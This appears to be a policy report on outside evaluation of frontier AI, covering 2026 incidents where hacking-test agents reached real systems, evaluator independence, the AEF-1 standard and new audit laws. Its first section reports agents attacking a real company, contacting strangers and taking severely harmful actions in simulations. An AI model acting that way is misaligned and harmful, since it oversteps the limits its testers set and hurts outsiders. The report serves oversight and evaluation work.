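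Responsibility may also be shared. Irregular built the environment, while Anthropic wrote the instructions, supplied a model without its usual filters and did not verify that the environment was isolated. Anthropic has said it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a good approach to repairs but does not commit it to paying anyone.

Anti-hacking laws are hard to apply to these accidents, because an evaluator that thought its agents were offline did not knowingly enter anyone's computer without permission, and a model can't be a defendant. That would change if staff saw an agent attacking a stranger's computer and let it continue. UK AISI knew that its agents were online but did not intend them to attack anyone. In Britain, people can sue a government department for negligence but generally can't have one prosecuted.

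In August, Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any victims were considering legal action and whether police had been in touch. None answered. Congress also asked about the hacks that month, and Zvi Mowshowitz called its questions "remarkably good" in the newsletter *AI #181*. Those questions may lead to new rules, but they don't compensate a small company for a week spent replacing passwords and restoring records.

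Developers could deal with much of this in advance through their contracts. A contract could name one party to pay outsiders for damage from a test, up to a stated amount and without requiring proof of fault. Victims would then not have to work out whose mistake let the agent in, and the two companies could settle blame between themselves.

### New safeguards, and which of them bind anyone

Developers have the most immediate power over evaluators, since they can withhold the model. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. By the end of August it had resumed them and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to its list of practices. In September it described these practices as requirements for partners. An evaluator that wants access must follow them, but Anthropic wrote them and can waive them.

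Under the practices, evaluators must state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed. They should phrase a boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoid claims such as "You do not have internet access". If such a claim turns out to be false, a model that has read it may dismiss whatever it finds online as part of the test. If a run breaks the stated limits, a monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

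Anthropic has also promised stricter checks on its vendors and says it follows the same practices in its own tests. OpenAI announced in August that it would review how it approves internet access, handles credentials, decides when to stop a test and learns of incidents at outside evaluators. It planned to bring together other developers, evaluators and national AI institutes to agree on shared practices.

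Governments have so far offered advice. On November 12, 2026, Australia's cyber security agency published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*. The guidance is mainly for senior leaders in organisations that test what AI can do in cyber security. Its recommendations include working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, giving the agent passwords that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. An evaluator that follows Anthropic's advice on wording prompts still needs a network that blocks the agent if it ignores them.

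The Australian guidance creates no penalty for an evaluator who disregards it. It could still have some legal effect, because a court deciding whether an evaluator took reasonable care may look at what official guidance recommended at the time.

Contracts should also make past runs traceable. Anthropic's first search missed an entire incident because the company did not know which of its records came from machines with internet access. An evaluator could label every run with the model, environment version and network settings, and keep those labels and the logs for several years. If someone later found a flaw, the evaluator could list the affected runs within hours and tell every client at once. This would take little work compared with searching 481 million transcripts, and it would have let Irregular give a number instead of "a handful".

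None of these measures covers someone who downloads a capable model and gives it hacking tools at home. Anti-hacking and negligence laws apply only after an agent has reached somebody else's computer.

### Whether isolation makes tests less realistic

Lahav and UK AISI have both argued that the best way to test some models' hacking skills may be to give them controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Without that access, an agent may fail only because it can't look up a manual or download a tool, as a criminal could. A developer may then release a dangerous model believing it is safe, which could hurt many more people than a badly contained test.

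The agents in the British test were online so that they could download tools, but the trouble came from what they posted and sent. An evaluator can copy software and reference material into the sandbox, or let agents read from a short list of approved sites while blocking messages, uploads and new accounts. A clever agent may still find a way to send information through a channel meant for receiving it, but such filters would have made it much harder for the agents in the British test to invent people and pester a maintainer.

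An open connection can also make a test's results less accurate. When Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it could not reach the fictional one, the run provided little evidence of whether it could solve the challenge Irregular had designed. A score is similarly poor evidence of skill if the agent found the answer on a website. Many tests of skill are therefore both safer and more accurate in a well-stocked sandbox.

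The objection is stronger when evaluators want to know how a model will behave, as opposed to what it can do. Anthropic built a simulated version of its incidents and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how far the result applies to the real world. More realistic simulations may not solve this problem, because models will have more reason to mistake the real internet for a replica as replicas become more convincing. An Anthropic research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet.

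That uncertainty is a real drawback of isolation, but it does not justify letting a model that may misbehave 30% of the time interact with strangers to resolve it. Evaluators should keep agents offline unless they can name a question they can answer only with live access. Even then, someone outside the team should approve the plan, and a monitor should be able to block an action before it leaves the sandbox.

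## Independence, access and disclosure

A developer can influence an outside evaluation without changing any of its results. Evaluators have responded mainly by disclosing the conditions they worked under. These disclosures help readers judge a report, but they have not yet given most evaluators more time or freedom.

### How developers influence tests they do not run

Reuters reported that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. For example, a developer that suspects its new model is dangerously good at hacking but mediocre at biology could invite only a biology evaluator. Every number in the report could be correct, and readers would still learn nothing about the main danger. Industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to a developer's internal ones, for use "where appropriate", and in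 practice the developer decides when that is.

A developer can also limit what an evaluator reviews. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, on chemical and biological weapons. That assignment is sensible given its expertise, but a favorable review of the chapter would not show that the rest of the report is sound.

Short notice limits which tests outside evaluators can run. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. In that time they can run question sets they already have, but they probably can't build a new test for an unexpected ability.

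Evaluators' access to models matters just as much. SecureBio asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, so that it can see what someone who got around the safeguards could do. An evaluator that gets only the filtered version may learn that the model refuses to answer, but little about what it can do. The tested version also needs to be close to the one customers will use, or the results may not apply to the released product.

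Free computing resources create a less obvious form of dependence on developers. METR uses the computing that developers provide for "evaluations, research, and engineering", so a dispute with one developer could disrupt its other research as well as its next evaluation.

Finally, a developer may control what the evaluator publishes and when. A report published a month after a model's release can't affect the release decision. The developer can also quote a favorable sentence in its own announcement, which is why SecureBio publishes separate reports alongside the developer's when it can.

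A well-known outside evaluator can negotiate with AI developers, because developers have publicly promised to work with outside evaluators and few organisations can do the job. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, therefore slightly overstated the case when he told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open in negotiations with evaluators shortly before it announced its agreement with METR. A three-person nonprofit would probably have had less success than METR.

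### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. SecureBio helped develop it, and METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) notes that METR staff contributed too, so evaluators largely wrote their own rules. In its published principles, SecureBio explains under five headings how it meets the standard.

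The evaluator has to get enough access and time to support its conclusions. SecureBio discloses which configurations of the model it could use and says publicly if its access was inadequate.

The developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must disclose other potential conflicts of interest, such as a competitor's stake in it or staff who also work for the developer. SecureBio also refuses any funding that depends on its results.

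SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information.

**Methods and results.** Readers need enough detail to interpret a score. SecureBio lists the tests it ran, the tools and settings it used, the results and the dates on which it had access.

**Sensitive information.** The evaluator can withhold hazardous material and protected intellectual property.

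Each evaluator fills in the checklist about itself, and no outside body appears to verify the answers. An evaluator that gives a false answer faces no obvious penalty beyond damage to its reputation if someone finds out. AEF-1 binds developers only if they agree to its terms in a contract. An evaluator that can't get what the standard recommends must either withdraw or proceed and disclose the shortfall.

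The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the most detailed criticism of the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The checklist's question about whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor would miss someone who left the developer last month or is about to join it. Scientific journals usually count older interests too, and *PNAS* includes those from the previous 48 months.

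Bak-Coleman gives two examples involving METR. A researcher credited on its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, had recently left the company, but this did not appear in the report's checklist. An evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, but METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosure section for the second case, so METR apparently disclosed the talks even though the checklist question did not cover them.

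AEF-1 bars control by the developer under test, but another weakness is that it does not expressly bar control by that developer's competitors, which may want a harsh report. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology handle this better. Members of their guideline panels who have ties to a company that makes a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

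The standard also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts clearly. An honest evaluator would therefore mention a pending job offer or a sister who founded the company, even without a specific question. But people are poor judges of which of their own ties matter, so specific questions are useful. Adding a few about the past four years, job negotiations and close relatives would take little effort.

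### SecureBio's four days with Astra

The AEF-1 standard suggests at least 20 business days, but OpenAI agreed to five for SecureBio's work on its Astra model, and SecureBio got four. According to NPR, SecureBio's AEF-1 disclosure gives all three figures and says SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment.

The disclosure that SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, had four days to test Astra before release helps readers interpret its findings. If SecureBio found that the model could do something dangerous, the finding stands, because more time would not have made the ability disappear. If it found no such ability, the model may be safe or SecureBio may have run out of time, which is most likely to affect results on long tasks with many steps.

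The disclosure could not change the schedule. The missing day may have had an innocent cause, such as a model version arriving late, but OpenAI did not have to replace it. SecureBio could have refused to continue, but the public might then have had no outside test of Astra's biological abilities. A partial test, honestly labelled as partial, was probably the better choice this time. If evaluators always accept partial tests, however, developers have little reason to offer them more time.

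OpenAI could print the same three numbers wherever it cites SecureBio's work. Someone who reads only OpenAI's summary now may never find SecureBio's list of what went wrong.

### Three embedded arrangements

Embedding is meant to solve some of these problems by keeping evaluators inside the company all year. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18, a few days after Anthropic announced its work with Accenture. The signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton but also staff of METR, SecureBio and other evaluators that would benefit from better terms. The letter sets five conditions:

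- Evaluators keep full editorial control. No frontier developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them or makes a payment depend on what they find.
- Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their findings and speak directly to the company's board. Redactions go through a time-limited process and protect only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
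- Developers do not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or lost funding.
- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The table compares the three main arrangements announced in late 2026. The details for OpenAI come from *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026).

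| | Anthropic and Accenture's Faculty | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Attacks on models, tests of safeguards and alignment | Risks, incidents and company practices | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Payment | Anthropic pays | None, but METR gets free use of models | METR takes no payment; the others' terms are less clear |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can comment on reports by new evaluators before approving them | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
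| Freedom to publish | Needs approval while the evaluator is new | No veto, and METR can criticise redactions | Assessors publish independently |

Faculty's arrangement is the furthest from the letter's conditions. The letter allows developers to pay evaluators as long as the money does not depend on the findings, so Anthropic's fee alone is not a breach. But Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. Anthropic also has the power to approve reports, which is hard to reconcile with full editorial control. When NPR asked about the conflict, Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention it.

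Arthur Andersen's work for Enron illustrates the reason for the letter's rule against other business. In 2000 the accounting firm earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for auditing its accounts, and Enron collapsed the following year. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that smaller evaluators face the more basic danger of needing one client's money to survive. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's evaluation fee, but it would still have a reason to protect the wider relationship.

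It is also unclear how much Faculty can see. NPR reported in September that Faculty's evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. A month later, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR was the only evaluator in Anthropic's top access tier.

METR's agreement comes much closer to the letter, because Anthropic cannot block its reports. It falls short mainly because Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models, which is not among the letter's exceptions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, also cannot see what the embedded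 team learns.

The reason for this caution became clearer in November, when OpenAI also chose METR. The nonprofit now examines two competitors, and a careless remark could reveal information worth a lot of money. Separating the teams reduces that risk, but it also stops METR from comparing what it learns at each company, which is one of the most useful things an outsider could do.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs compared the arrangement unfavourably with bank supervision in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, while METR's six have to read a whole company's internal reports and design their own tests. Krell advised treating the arrangement as a pilot and seeing whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models improve, which seems right.

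OpenAI does better on the variety of its assessors. Besides METR, it chose Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a research nonprofit; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. But its right to redact looks broader than Anthropic's, because a company can call almost anything confidential. Much will depend on how often OpenAI uses that right and whether an assessor can refuse a request for delay.

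Goodfire, which OpenAI has let look inside its systems, received an investment from OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, in April 2025. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake, if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the work on that ground alone. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but readers of a Goodfire report critical of OpenAI might still reasonably wonder about the company's motive.

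Anthropic's lower tiers also give reviewers who hope to move to a better tier a reason to be agreeable. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review, though this may not influence SecureBio's staff at all. AEF-1 does not address this incentive well, because the reward is future access and nobody has to promise it in writing.

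### The redactions in METR's November report

METR's report of November 5, 2026 shows how much a developer can remove without changing the conclusion. The project began before the embedding agreement and is separate from it. METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It analysed internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

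Anthropic then made extensive redactions, which prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that the missing material included some of the findings "that most informed our conclusions about risk". Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the factors that might stop the acceleration. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement about whether the trend will continue.

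Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make it "harder for others to check METR's work". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to speed up too. The second reason is serious, because faster progress elsewhere would worsen the danger METR was studying. But both reasons would justify the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

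The report also shows why a critical finding is an unreliable sign of independence. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. People worried about safety could read the report as a warning, while investors could read it as evidence that the company's technology was improving quickly. METR may well have had good reasons for its conclusion, but how alarming it sounds does not prove that Anthropic disliked it.

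### Friends, funders and effective altruism

Critics also question who evaluators know and where their donors' money comes from. Much of this criticism concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded a large part of AI safety research. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives see existing safety groups as too close to the top AI companies.

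In the most prominent example, one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. The timing matters because the investigator was not married to a board member during the investigation. It would help to know whether Christiano and OpenAI were already discussing the appointment then. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR.

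METR has itself disclosed many of its ties to AI companies. According to NPR, it revealed that its staff have friends and relatives at these companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs "required skills and potential bias". Staff must write down the full details of any conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This test is demanding on paper, but METR's own staff judge how the outsider would react.

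Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies that test to the whole field and suggests that the field may fail it. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, one METR board member used to advise Transluce, and both organisations are among OpenAI's four assessors. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies had funded the organisations that inspect oil companies.

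That comparison is effective but incomplete. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses warnings that AI may destroy humanity as "crank claims", does not identify a finding that an evaluator softened for a donor. The argument is about whether the public can trust the structure, so it holds even if every individual is honest. Still, despite its contacts at Anthropic, METR wrote in May 2026 that a survey in one of the company's risk reports provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

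The critics' complaints also imply opposite biases. Friendship with developers' staff would tend to make an evaluator lenient, while a background in effective altruism might make it too quick to predict catastrophe. These biases would not fully cancel out, because an evaluator could easily be too lenient about a friend's security failures and too alarmed about the long-term future in the same report.

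Evaluators' best defence of their ties to developers is that the field is small. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Nuclear safety, where Bloomfield has also worked, has the same problem. A rule against hiring anyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems.

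The field's small size explains some ties between evaluators and AI companies, but it doesn't justify all of them. An evaluator can keep a former OpenAI employee as a technical adviser and have someone else write the conclusions about OpenAI. It can also forbid staff to discuss jobs with a company while they are evaluating it, and rent a different office. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluation, noted that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate AI systems too. Many of them have fewer ties to the companies, but often less access.

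Evaluators' donors deserve the same scrutiny as their staff. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose whether their donors hold stakes in AI companies. Evaluators could simply ask their largest donors and publish the answers.

### Secrets on both sides

Developers worry that evaluators will leak or lose a valuable model, and evaluators have a less familiar worry that developers will see their tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on access has focused on the developer's security and often overlooked the evaluator's. It argues that people can't fully trust the results unless the evaluator has privacy too.

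When an evaluator sends a question to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can usually read and keep the question. It could then train its next model on the answers, either deliberately or by accidentally including old records in a large dataset. The next model would score higher without being any more capable. A developer could also train a model to refuse the exact requests used in a safeguard test while still complying with slightly different ones, which would make the model look safer than it was.

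SecureBio's contracts forbid developers to train on any part of its tests. It keeps the solutions private and reports only overall statistics, so that a developer can't identify which tasks to practise. It also puts unusual strings of text in its test files. If one of those strings appears in public, or a model can repeat it, someone has probably leaked the file.

SecureBio's most useful defence is a holdout set, a group of tasks that it never shares with anyone outside. It regularly compares a model's scores on these tasks with its scores on the others. If a new model scored 80% on the older tasks but only 60% on equally difficult holdout tasks, the developer had probably trained on the older ones. The comparison becomes less reliable over time because each run on a developer's servers could expose the holdout questions, so evaluators need a supply of new ones. MLCommons, an industry consortium,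 built its AILuminate test with reserve sets of prompts for this purpose, according to MINT Research.

A stronger solution is to make the questions unreadable to the developer. Three Google DeepMind researchers, quoted by MINT Research, wrote in connection with a recent pilot that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this to matter most for tests of hacking and tests by governments. One general way to do this is to run the model and the questions together in a sealed computing environment that neither side can inspect and that releases only the answers or scores. Both sides then have to trust the hardware, and the evaluator also needs proof that the sealed model is the one the developer will sell.

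Keeping hacking tests completely secret from the developer would be unwise, because a developer that can't see what an agent is doing can't help stop it. Several agents needed to be stopped in 2026. An evaluator could hide the questions but share a live record of the outside addresses the agent contacts. That would reveal little about the test and still let the developer end a run that had gone wrong.

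Embedded evaluators may be unable to keep their notes private from the company they are evaluating. METR's six embedded staff use Anthropic's hardware, and companies can usually monitor their own computers. Nothing suggests that Anthropic reads METR's drafts, but an agreement that explicitly banned this would help, as would letting METR interview employees in private. METR asked developers for private interviews the day before Anthropic announced the deal, according to Reuters.

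Evaluators can also easily use test secrecy as an excuse for vague reporting. The Canadian AI Safety Institute accepts that evaluators may withhold details if sharing them would undermine a test's validity, but it still expects them to document their methods, the system they tested and the uncertainty in their results, which they can do without publishing the test questions.

### What disclosure achieves without enforcement

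Disclosure is most useful when it is specific. A reader who learns that an evaluator had "four business days instead of 20" can adjust how much weight to give a reassuring result. A disclosure that "some staff have close personal relationships with AI company staff" is much harder to use, because the reader doesn't know whether to discount the findings slightly or ignore them.

Experiments on financial advice suggest that people handle disclosed conflicts of interest badly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Evaluators have more reason to be careful than a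 stranger in an experiment, because they publish under their own names and want to be trusted in the future. But disclosing a conflict may still not make it harmless.

Disclosures are also useful only if someone reads them. One motivated critic, Bak-Coleman, found gaps in METR's checklists without any special powers, by comparing them with public career histories. Each year, the AI Evaluator Forum could check a random sample of its members' checklists in the same way, publish the errors, and suspend members that repeatedly leave out important conflicts. Because the Forum would be checking its own members, at least some of the reviewers should come from outside the field.

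None of that would give SecureBio the 16 days it was missing. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Until then, evaluators could agree on a minimum, perhaps ten business days for a major model, and refuse to let a developer call anything shorter an independent evaluation. They could still run the shorter test and publish it under a plainer name, such as "preliminary check". A developer could look for a less scrupulous evaluator, but only a few dozen of these organisations exist, so people would probably notice.

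## Registering, accrediting and licensing evaluators

Almost anyone can call themselves an AI evaluator, and readers of an evaluator's report often can't tell whether the evaluator is competent. Developers are better judges of skill, but they may prefer a lenient evaluator. Professional bodies and governments have therefore begun to decide who counts as qualified. Illinois and California passed laws on the subject in 2026, although neither state's rules for auditors apply before 2028.

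### Four kinds of status

Registration puts an evaluator's name on an official list. Certification shows clients that an individual has passed an exam or completed a course. Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorised body that an organisation meets set requirements for competence and conduct. A licence is legal permission to do something that is illegal without one.

| Status | Who usually decides | What they check | How a holder loses it | Can others still test? |
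|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A government office | Identity and declarations about methods | Breaking the registry's rules | Yes, unless a law reserves the work |
| Certification of a person | A professional body or training company | Knowledge, and sometimes experience | Misconduct or failing to renew | Yes |
| Accreditation of an organisation | An industry or national accreditation body | Staff, methods, records and quality control | Failing a reassessment | Yes, but some clients may refuse to hire them |
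| Licence | A government | Whatever the law demands, often competence and independence | The regulator suspends or revokes it | No, for the work that the licence covers |

Despite its name, California's new "registry" works partly like a licence, because from 2029 it will be illegal to carry out certain audits without registering.

### Accrediting firms and certifying people

CREST, an international nonprofit that accredits cybersecurity firms, launched a standard in August 2026 for firms that test the security of AI systems. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a firm must already hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. Assessors look at the firm's staff skills, its methods for finding AI-specific flaws, its quality controls and the evidence behind its conclusions.

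They also expect a firm to test what surrounds the model, such as the data it retrieves, the tools it can use and the systems that act on its answers. This addresses Majumdar and colleagues' complaint that AI red-teamers focus on the model and neglect everything else.

The accreditation would help a bank choose a firm to test the security of its customer-service chatbot. It would help much less in choosing a firm to test whether a model can give instructions for making a pathogen, because the standard covers only security. Firms can do either job without it. CREST says its members, who stand to win business from the standard, asked for it. It would therefore be useful to know how many applicants fail, since the accreditation gives buyers no information if everyone passes.

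Certificates for individuals already exist. The examples in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) include credentials from ISACA, an association of technology auditors, and from BABL AI, the audit firm for which Brown writes. An exam can show that someone understands how to sample a model's answers, but not that their employer will give them enough time to do it.

Britain is also starting with individual evaluators. In September 2025 its technology department published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, meaning independent checks that others can rely on. Brown reports that the department committed £11 million to an innovation fund and convened a group to prepare a code of ethics and a skills framework for a future profession. These steps prepare for certifying individuals, and perhaps later for accrediting firms, but they do not restrict who may test AI systems.

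### The missing yardstick

An accreditation body has to know what counts as good work. Brown argues that auditors settled much of this long ago. The international standard ISAE 3000 sets out how an independent professional should gather evidence and give an opinion on subjects other than past financial results. It requires the criteria for that opinion to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. For example, an auditor can check whether a hiring tool selects men and women at rates within a stated distance of each other, but not the bare claim that it "is fair".

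Those criteria do not yet exist for most claims about AI. Their absence caused problems when Europe's Digital Services Act made very large online platforms pay for independent audits. According to Brown, the big accounting firms could check whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but they struggled to judge how its algorithms behaved, and each firm had to invent its own tests of what was good enough.

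The same problem would be worse for advanced models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. An accreditation body can still check whether an evaluator keeps records, manages conflicts of interest and secures its computers, but it should be much more cautious about certifying that the evaluator's tests predict what will happen in the world.

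### Rating the audit as well as the auditor

A competent evaluator can produce a weak audit if the developer gives it very little access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a particular audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | How soon it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | Matches the best current practice; proposed as the baseline for frontier AI |
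| AAL-2 | Sees more unpublished material, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's claims for granted and examines its systems and processes more completely | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra model would probably reach AAL-1 at most, however good SecureBio's scientists are. METR's embedded staff at Anthropic might get close to AAL-2. If the level were printed on each report, readers would know not to treat the two as equal.

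AAL-2 falls far short of AAL-4. An AAL-2 auditor may interview employees and read internal documents and still miss others that the company has hidden. Brundage and colleagues want research and pilot projects to make the upper levels possible. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, for instance because the developer has changed the model.

They propose an accreditation programme for auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialties. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme and could revoke accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. The government would approve the new body's standards, but the body could revise its methods as quickly as private industry does. Many of the 48 contributors work for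 organisations that might seek accreditation, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so other people should help set the requirements.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. The audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, these companies must hire an auditor every year.

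Illinois does not license or register these auditors. The developer chooses one with "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. If Anthropic still holds its investment in Goodfire, it probably couldn't hire that company as its auditor, though OpenAI could.

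The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. In the final report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any important failures, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

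The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. An official who suspected that a redaction hid an embarrassing finding would need another legal power to check, which is a serious weakness in a law whose purpose is verification.

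The audit is also narrow. It checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed a safety framework covering the topics the law lists. A developer could pass by addressing every topic while promising little on each.

The law firm Cooley (2026) warns clients that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. Developers may respond by fixing problems before the audit, which would be a good result, but they may also press for vague wording.

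### California's two laws

California regulates auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026.

The first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), sets up the registry. It covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct these audits. Applicants list the laws they audit against, any accreditations they hold and the standards they apply. The state does not use an exam to check any of this, and its website must say that registration is not an endorsement.

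Registered auditors can't audit their own work or accept a job with the client during the audit. They also can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had an important role at the client in what is being audited. They must state what they were unable to examine and keep their evidence for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct through the registry's website. The state can remove an auditor after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

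An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final law drops that ban, so an auditor could apply for a job with the client immediately after an audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

Red-teamers who look for jailbreaks should not need to register, because they are testing a model and not a company's legal compliance. It is less clear whether a nonprofit would need to register to check, uninvited, that OpenAI had followed its published safety framework, as California requires of large developers. The law defines an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party, but its ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person". Free-speech law would probably protect the nonprofit,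 but the state agency should still confirm in its regulations that unpaid public criticism is not a covered audit.

The second law concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), a term that elsewhere usually means private bodies that a government would license to check AI developers or their systems. California's version is closer to voluntary accreditation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must publish criteria by January 1, 2028, and will designate auditors that show expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. Each IVO will report annually on its methods and relevant changes to its funding.

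### What verification would protect a developer from

The original idea behind SB 813 was to give companies some legal immunity if they volunteered for outside checks and met the standard. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Fathom, the nonprofit that has promoted IVOs across the country, wanted states to adopt this arrangement. An early text of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when the injury happened. The injured person would have had to overturn that presumption to win.

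The final law has no such presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to one of the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive. For example, if a certified chatbot tells someone to take a fatal dose of a medicine, the developer can present its audit to the jury, but the family can show that the auditor never tested medical advice.

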